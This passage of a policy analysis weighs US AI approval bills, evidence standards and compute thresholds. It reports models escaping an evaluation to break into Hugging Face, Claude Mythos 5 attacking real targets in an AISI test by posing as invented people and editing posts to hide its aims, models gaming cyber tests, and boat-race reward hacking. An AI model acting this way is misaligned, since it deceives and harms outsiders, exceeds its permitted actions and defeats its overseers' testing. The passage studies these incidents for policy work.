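If the chances shrink quickly as disasters get worse, the total for all disasters settles at about 0.07. If they shrink slowly, each worse disaster adds twice as much as the one before, so the total has no limit, even though the chance of any disaster on the list is only 2 per cent. Statisticians call this slow decline a fat tail. Weitzman thought it natural to expect one when data are scarce. People who have seen only a few outcomes do not know how widely outcomes vary, so they have to allow for more variation than they have seen so far.

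William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on the value of an extra dollar rising without limit as consumption approaches zero. That would imply that society should spend nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, which nobody does or wants to do. Weitzman accepted that the true figure is not infinite. An analyst can cap the loss by putting some value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap chosen and on the shape of the tail, about which there is almost no evidence.

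Weitzman mentioned runaway computer systems among several other possible catastrophes that might deserve similar treatment. For legislators, the theorem is mainly useful as a warning about calculations that are reassuring because someone assumed a thin-tailed probability distribution. It does not identify a safeguard that works, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer approval to disclosure or liability.

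### Three objections

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that anyone who justifies a precaution by describing a possible disaster must let opponents object by describing a disaster the precaution might cause. An approval law, for example, might delay an AI model that would have stopped a pandemic. Winter and Bullock use the same reasoning when they say that AI's benefits could be infinite too. The best reply is that a three-month delay would cause a catastrophe only if the pandemic arrived in those months and no model already in use was good enough to stop it. An agency could also let vaccine researchers use the model before everyone else. Both replies get weaker as the delay gets longer.

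Another worry is that tiny probabilities of vast harm can be used to justify anything. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom describes an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical number of happy days in exchange for his wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a number large enough to make the exchange look like a good bet. A legislator who multiplied the harm of every imaginable extinction by its probability would be open to the same trick. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to prevent this. Supporters of approval also deny that the probability is tiny, and the objection doesn't apply to people who think it is one in three. They have evidence that the threat of cyberattacks is realistic, since AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. Mike Johnson and Jacob Coxon disagree about whether the threat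 of extinction is realistic.

The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model, holding back the American one does not prevent the catastrophe, so the two rows of the maximin table have the same worst case. Most of the capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

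A three-month review would use up much of that lead in products, though not necessarily in research, because a company could keep working on its next model during the review. It would also give hospitals and software companies time to repair weaknesses before a similar model became available to download. But without agreement abroad, an American approval requirement can delay this kind of danger only by months. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, seem to have accepted this point in July 2026. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

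### The MONITOR Act

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and independent verification organisations would carry them out.

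Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already brought this idea to Congress in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which directed the Department of Energy to test advanced systems. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that companies could not sell a system across state lines until it met the bill's safety criteria. The bill's stated purpose was to give Congress data for later oversight, so it would have both gathered information and restricted release.

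The Trump administration has also been reviewing models before release, without a statute. In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess) reported that the government was close to finishing a voluntary framework, but that it was unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really refuse. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's … Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) called the framework licensing in practice. The administration had still not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

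Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put this practice into law. That gives even people who dislike licensing a good reason to support the bill. If companies need the government's permission anyway, they are better off with published criteria that Congress has debated than with a document they may not be allowed to read.

Approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, however, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, before any release. Requiring a licence to release a model is a sensible protection against misuse by customers, but a model that its developer cannot control may do damage much earlier.

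### The SAFE AI Act

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act deals with that earlier period. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline in November and a draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, Maloy said that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The statement also promises civil penalties, incident reporting and due process for companies.

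According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This combination is close to Steven Shavell's advice to use regulation and liability together, since each makes up for some of the other's failures.

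Evaluators who work inside a company learn things that never reach a written report, but they may also come to see the risks as its staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s, and it reassigns them after a few years partly to keep them from adopting the plant's view. An AI evaluator would also be tempted by a job offer from the company at several times a government salary.

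The most unusual part of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit the pace of development by holding companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors with little human involvement. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce, because officials can count computer chips but have no agreed unit for capability.

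A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress also lets officials stop a release, but it places a different burden on the government by requiring officials to find the danger first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Registered independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay |
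| What decides a release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The government can block it only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |
| State laws | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place | Overrides some |

Anthropic's draft covers risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, and uses the casualty and damage threshold common in recent US bills. The company calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, replies that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" matters most under technical uncertainty, because if the tests are inconclusive, a developer would probably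 have to wait under the MONITOR Act but could go ahead under Anthropic's draft.

### Showing safety without an accepted test

Many tests are likely to be inconclusive. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because "the tests don't exist yet". Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model in every way they think of, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

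Some arithmetic shows why. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 10,000 tests in a row might still fail 3 times in every 10,000, which would mean 300 failures over a million similar requests from the public. To show that the failure rate was below one in a billion, evaluators would need about three billion passes in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of request they had tried. No company could satisfy an approval law that demanded direct proof that a catastrophe would not happen.

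Regulators in other industries have managed without proof of safety. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they had identified the major hazards and controlled them. The regulator must accept this argument before the platform may operate. An AI developer could similarly argue that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a pathogen, or that several separate safeguards would all have to fail before it did harm.

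The value of a safety case depends on the people who examine it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. AI companies' safety cases could go wrong in the same way if, as Daniel Kokotajlo complains, the companies readily believe they have solved a problem.

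An agency might have more success asking whether a new model is much more capable than one that millions of people have already used for a year without disaster. If not, the earlier model's record is decent evidence that the new one is safe. Limits on the growth of capabilities would help by keeping each new model similar enough to the last for this comparison to be informative. They would not help if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly, as some abilities have in smaller models.

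Legislators would also have to decide what happens when the agency has not reached a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a different proposal, in which CAISI must evaluate every model but the developer may release it if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a rule restrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to meet its deadlines. The drug law that Kelsey worked under had the same defect. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey had to keep finding it incomplete. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. Without any deadline, though, an understaffed agency could block models by falling behind. The precautionary view favours accepting that risk, which makes the agency's budget nearly as important as its powers.

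### The eighteen-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main requirements would start in September 2028. At the pace Hedlin describes, open-weight models would by then have long overtaken the best closed models available when the bill passed, at least at cyber tasks. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

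The 18 months would be hard to shorten by much, and even that could be optimistic. CAISI would have to write standards for tests that do not exist and recruit evaluators whom the companies also want to hire. New York's AI office has been slow to hire. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

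The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The sponsors say these powers are targeted at a "serious and immediate danger", so until late 2028 officials would have to discover the danger before they could act. For its first year and a half, the strongest precautionary bill in Congress would therefore work much like the approach its supporters think inadequate. Congress could shorten this period by starting some duties early, such as giving evaluators access to models before the standards are ready, so that they can learn what to test in the meantime.

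### Whether approval would end open-weight releases

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter arguing that open-weight AI widens access, strengthens competition and gives users more control. They asked policymakers for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) complains that safety proposals often assume a single company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards, which is not how open development works.

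Requiring approval is especially awkward for open-weight models. Much of a closed model's safety comes from filters, monitoring and the company's ability to cut off a user. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that users can often remove the safeguards. An open developer would therefore have to show that its model was safe without any safeguards. A small model could pass because it can't do much harm, but the most capable models might not.

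The complaint that requiring approval would end open release is probably right about frontier models, but not about all models. A supporter of precaution would also say that approval makes most sense for open-weight release, because it is the one kind of release that nobody can take back. An agency could let a company offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later, once people had seen what the model could do and had time to prepare.

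The difficulty is that Chinese developers would not need approval. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. If an approval law stopped American companies from publishing strong models, many users would download Chinese ones instead, and the public would be no safer from anyone determined to misuse such models.

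American constitutional law may add another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring the censor to go to court promptly and prove that a film is not protected. If judges applied that rule to model weights, the government would bear the burden of proof, and an approval law for open-weight models would no longer be precautionary.

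## How much evidence a legislature should wait for

People who favour liability, disclosure or approval laws disagree partly about how much evidence of danger a legislature needs before it acts. Congress acted without a precedent when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before any power reactor had caused a disaster. In 2024, people began to argue publicly about whether a legislature should also act on AI before a disaster, in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed.

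### The demand for evidence

That August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. She supported laws against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw ample evidence of other harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored.

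Lofgren also wanted evidence that the remedy would work. SB 1047 tied developers' duties to official guidance and standard tests that did not exist yet, so nobody could say whether complying would make a company any safer. This is the stronger half of her letter, because a legislature can be right about a danger and still impose a duty that does nothing to reduce it. She also expected the bill to do harm, since large companies might stop publishing the open models that many smaller firms build on. A federal report had just recommended monitoring such models rather than restricting them.

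NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, made the argument more bluntly. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. NetChoice accepted reassuring evidence less critically, relying on research that concluded language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what models have done since.

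The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of probability. They write of the risk from human-level AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (*AI Snake Oil*, 2024, quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They have a point. If one expert puts the risk at one in three and another at one in a million, and neither can show how they reached the number, an expensive law should not depend on which of them the committee heard from.

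A legislature that refuses to estimate the probability of a harm still has to vote. If a restriction costs C and would prevent a harm H, it is worth having when the probability of the harm is greater than C/H. For a $20 billion restriction that would prevent $100 billion of harm, that threshold is one in five. If the harm would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to one in 500. If a $20 million reporting rule could prevent the $100 billion harm, its threshold would be only one in 5,000. Voting no is a bet that the probability is below the threshold. The amount of evidence a legislature should wait for therefore depends on what the law would cost, which is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who demands the same proof for every AI bill.

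Scott Wiener answered Lofgren within days. His *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) cited developers' warnings that their models might help people make weapons, and a prediction by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Wiener also replied that a legislature that waited for the missing standards to become completely clear would never pass anything. He was probably right about that, but his evidence of danger was mainly expert opinion.

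### Marginal risk

People who ask for evidence often ask specifically for evidence of marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock and a library book explains it equally well, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero, however many burglars use it. In symbols, it is

(p₁ − p₀) × H

where p₁ is the probability of the harm with the technology and p₀ is the probability without it.

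In her remark about scientific evidence, Lofgren cited a 2024 paper on open foundation models by Kapoor and colleagues, which proposed a way to assess the models' risks. They found that existing research was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added. Lofgren used this finding almost as if it showed that the risk was low. The finding also concerned only open models, whereas SB 1047 covered closed ones as well.

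Marginal risk is still a useful idea, because it stops legislators from blaming AI for everything people do with it. But the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new model makes a disaster 10 per cent more likely than the last one did. No single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the disaster is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. An approval agency that compared each model only with its predecessor would approve all ten, so it should also measure risk from a fixed date.

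### Who produces the evidence, and what it misses

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that a legislature which relies on the evidence it already has will systematically neglect some dangers.

AI companies hold much of the information about AI risks and choose what to release. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies may also prefer not to record dangers in writing, since lawyers warn them that such documents can be used to persuade a jury. University researchers are not fully independent either, because most computer science professors have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based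 AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

Researchers can test whether an AI model insults a particular group far more easily than they can test how it affects a society, and no one can measure a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think that record helped engineers to discount safety warnings. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent.

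Tobacco companies, and later industries facing rules on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, asked for more research long after there was good reason to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues print three anonymous quotations and invite readers to guess their sources, which are a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom.

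The quiz is a little unfair because people also ask for more evidence when an alarm is false, and it would have been useful if more of them had done so over Alar. By 1965 researchers had followed the health of a great many smokers, but there are no past AI catastrophes to study. The history is a good reason to ask who gains from a delay, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Laws that produce evidence

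Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule will improve that understanding.

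They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and records of computing power. Courts could also compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make it risky to write careless ones. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen by February 2025, and the United States and Britain had adopted one each. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted several. A legislature can judge these laws by whether they produce usable information, even if nobody has yet shown that the danger is real.

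Bias in the published evidence does not by itself support a restriction. The true risk may be higher than it looks, but the bias is no guide to whether it is twice as high or a thousand times as high. Someone who wants to block releases needs a further argument, such as that the harm would be irreversible. Casper and colleagues are fairly close to Lofgren, who supported SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers. Her objections are strongest against the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and much weaker against its incident reporting requirement.

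Process rules can also become an excuse for delay. A legislature that hasn't decided what it is looking for can collect reports for ten years and act no sooner than if it had collected none.

### What can count as evidence before a disaster

Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California after the veto, count prediction, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. That list is sensible for a danger without precedent, though some of these kinds of evidence are more reliable than others.

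Tests of a model's abilities are the most direct evidence, but they are easy to misread. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and it has shown that models can do harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that regulators should keep checking whether a test still measures what it was meant to, since developers and models adapt to it. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, partly because the technology changes quickly.

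Near misses show what models do outside a laboratory, but often only the developer can find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations, which found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done, and found nothing else as serious. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is not a useful accident rate, because the models in most of those transcripts probably had no internet access.

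A legislature can also commission scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on the historical record counts only disasters that have happened, a habit they call the Lucretius problem. They propose keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters who price the scenarios, and repeating the exercise so that more possible disasters get an estimate.

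Describing a scenario in detail can make people less frightened as well as more. It is hard to estimate the probability that "AI causes an epidemic", but a scenario with five necessary steps, each with an even chance of succeeding once the previous one has, has a probability of 1 in 32. Writing out the steps also shows where a law might interrupt them. In a RAND exercise that Carpenter and colleagues describe, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. But the same teams might have found a deadlier plan with more time, and nobody may ever find out if underwriters misjudge a scenario. Scenarios are better for identifying which dangers to investigate than for deciding whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

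### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have run large experiments on only a few catastrophic risks, including the chance that a language model will help an amateur make a pathogen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants had no teacher or written protocol, and tried five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

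Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The comparison therefore directly measures marginal risk, which is the risk the models add beyond internet access alone.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
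| Forecast for finishing the three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Actually finished the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Finished the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The AI models made no significant difference to whether participants finished the core tasks. They may have helped a little with individual steps, since the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

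Biologists, other subject experts and people with good forecasting records had predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, but it did not raise it at all. One bad forecast does not discredit expert judgement in general. However, Wiener had relied on the same kind of judgement a year earlier, and Lofgren's caution looks justified on this point.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished in either group that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But a catastrophe would require only one capable group to succeed, whereas the trial tested average beginners using models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn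 against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A ratio also could not settle the matter for a legislator, because the size of the risk depends on how likely an epidemic is without AI. If the yearly chance of a home-made epidemic without AI is one in a million, even the top of the range, 2.62, raises it only to about one in 380,000. If it is one in a thousand, the same ratio raises it to about one in 380. The trial was not designed to estimate that baseline chance.

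### The July 2026 test

AISI produced a more alarming finding by accident, during a routine exercise in which seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, for example by finding protected data on a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall.

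In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look innocent. The maintainer refused. AISI's staff noticed only three days after the first of these actions, when their security system flagged unusual traffic. They then shut everything down within an hour. They found no resulting harm.

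The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks that public versions have. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. But it also misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed.

One possible excuse is that the model thought the people were part of the simulation. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by recreating the exercise in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's written reasoning often concluded that the targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers got similar results from other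 companies' models, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

The test is good evidence that a model can deceive strangers to finish a task without being asked to deceive them, which a legislator could reasonably have doubted beforehand. But the attempt targeted one software project and an alert volunteer stopped it, so it falls far short of showing that such conduct is common in ordinary use, or that it could kill fifty people or do a billion dollars of damage. AISI declines to say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, though it thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

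The comparison with existing tools is also less useful here than in the biology trial. Criminals already plant malicious code in public software, but in this case an AI did it without any person intending it, and there is no earlier record of such attacks to compare it with.

Hong and colleagues studied people whose tasks required manual skill, using models from 2025. A year later, AISI tested software that could act by itself, so it would be a mistake to average the two findings and call the evidence mixed. Together, they support controlling how companies test and run autonomous agents more strongly than restricting what chatbots tell beginners about biology, at least until someone repeats the trial with current models.

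### Findings that would move each side

A larger version of the biology trial could change the minds of people who agree with Lofgren. With about 300 people in each group, it would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate. If beginners with current models finished twice as often as those with only the internet, it would be much harder to call the danger theoretical. The same would be true if an agent caused serious damage in ordinary use, or if AISI repeated its exercise and agents still attacked outsiders even though the task was solvable, the safeguards were on and the instructions clearly forbade such attacks.

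Supporters of approval laws should worry less if experienced biologists using the newest models also gained nothing, or if unauthorised attacks became rarer with each generation of models, including in tests that the models did not recognise as tests. So far the attacks have not become steadily rarer. In September 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted them in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

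Some people on each side would keep their position whatever these results showed. Those who expect the catastrophe to arrive without warning have no reason to be reassured by a quiet year, and anyone who insists on seeing a mass-casualty event before legislating cannot support a law meant to prevent the first one. Legislators should still ask witnesses what result would change their minds, and do so before paying for the study.

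## Whether a statute can define the danger

Once legislators have enough evidence to act, they must define which companies, models and events their law covers. AISI's exercise might persuade them to regulate how companies test autonomous agents, but they would still need to specify which agents they mean and what counts as losing control of one. Companies must be able to follow these definitions in advance, and judges must be able to apply them afterwards. Since nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, drafters use a proxy that can be measured. For frontier models, this is usually the amount of computation used in training.

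### Speed limits and safe driving

In 1991 the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used a speed limit of 55 miles an hour to explain why laws rely on proxies. The limit's purpose is safe driving, but it is underinclusive because it allows some dangerous driving, such as 50 in thick fog, and overinclusive because it forbids some harmless driving, such as 60 on an empty, dry road. It still works better than a sign telling people to "drive safely", because drivers know what to do and the police can check whether they did it.

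Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor, compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write because the legislature has to work out the details in advance, but a standard costs more to use because everyone who wants to obey it has to guess what it requires or pay for advice until a judge decides. A rule is therefore the better choice when similar situations come up often.

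Suppose a rule for releasing AI models costs $10 million to research and write, and $10,000 each time a company applies it. A standard requiring "reasonable" precautions costs $1 million to write, but a company spends $100,000 on lawyers and experts each time it works out what "reasonable" means. The rule costs $9 million more at the start and saves $90,000 per decision, so it recovers the extra cost after 100 decisions. If five developers each make ten such decisions a year, that takes two years. A rule that becomes obsolete in eighteen months would never recover the extra cost. This is an argument for standards when technology changes fast, although a court may not explain what the standard requires until after a catastrophe.

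### When a proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Bullock and Winter, borrows the idea of misspecification from AI research to describe how proxies fail in law. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, because points were easier to work with than its place in the race. The system learned to drive in tight circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and earning a very high score without finishing the course. A legal rule becomes misspecified in much the same way when its proxy no longer tracks its purpose.

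A rule can be misspecified without being ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning "vehicles" from a park. People can argue about whether a bicycle is a vehicle. An electric car clearly is one, but if the rule's purpose was to protect visitors from diesel fumes, banning the car does nothing to serve it.

Companies can also deliberately avoid triggering a proxy. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department took a year to extend the restriction to the modified chips. An AI developer could similarly stop training just short of 10^26 operations.

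### Digital tape, black boxes and orbits

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because it covered too little. Record companies and the makers of taping equipment had argued for years about whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress allowed the copies but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It expected digital audio tape to become standard in homes and carefully wrote the law's definitions to fit tape. One definition excluded recordings stored on any object that also held computer programs, which in practice meant hard drives.

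Few households bought a digital tape recorder. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that the Act did not apply, because the Rio copied music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any device could escape the royalty by passing music through a computer first. Bullock and Winter blame Congress for being too confident about the future. But the exclusion of hard drives also suited computer makers, who did not want to pay royalties on every drive, so better foresight might not have prevented it.

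Congress used much broader words in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It banned any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" whose main purpose was to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Howard Coble, one of the congressmen behind the Act, said the clause targeted "black boxes", physical devices like those used to unscramble cable television. Those boxes never arrived; pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the clause to that software and even to links to websites that offered it. Earlier courts had treated computer code as speech, so applying the clause to software raised a constitutional problem that nobody in Congress had expected, although the ban survived.

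Whether this clause was misspecified depends on what Congress wanted it to do. Bullock and Winter say it was, because it banned more than its drafters intended. They are right if Congress wanted to ban one kind of gadget. But if Congress wanted to stop people from distributing tools for piracy, the broad wording kept the clause from becoming as useless as the Audio Home Recording Act.

The same thing can happen to a treaty about nuclear weapons. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then deployed a missile designed to enter an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a circuit. An object that has not completed a circuit is not in orbit, so the missile did not break the treaty, even though it could evade the American early-warning system. The United States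 eventually extended its warning system, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named these missiles.

A numerical proxy can also become outdated. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept improving, so the government raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006. A law based on the computation behind a single AI model could have a similar problem, because several models can work together, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

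Bullock and Winter chose these cases to illustrate how rules for new technology fail. They did not count the rules that worked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their list.

### Compute, money and capability

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out whether the law applies before training starts. A common estimate of the number of operations needed is

6 × (adjustable numbers in the model) × (tokens of training text)

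Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Officials can check this figure against the chips the developer used and the length of the training run.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer resources. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then three years after a law set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer could get the same ability from 1.25 × 10^25 and have no obligations under that law. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push more unremarkable models over the threshold. Training compute also excludes the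 computation a model uses when it runs, which affects how hard a task it can do.

Legislators can instead set a threshold based on a model's training cost or its developer's revenue. Revenue thresholds spare start-ups paperwork, but they can miss a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on federal AI bills, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion although it had almost nothing to sell.

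The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to fix this by counting spending on AI as well as revenue. But a "large" developer must have both $1 billion of spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, so a laboratory with no sales stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Developers in that tier must report incidents, but they have to publish a report about a model only when they deploy it, so a laboratory that never deployed its model would not have to publish one.

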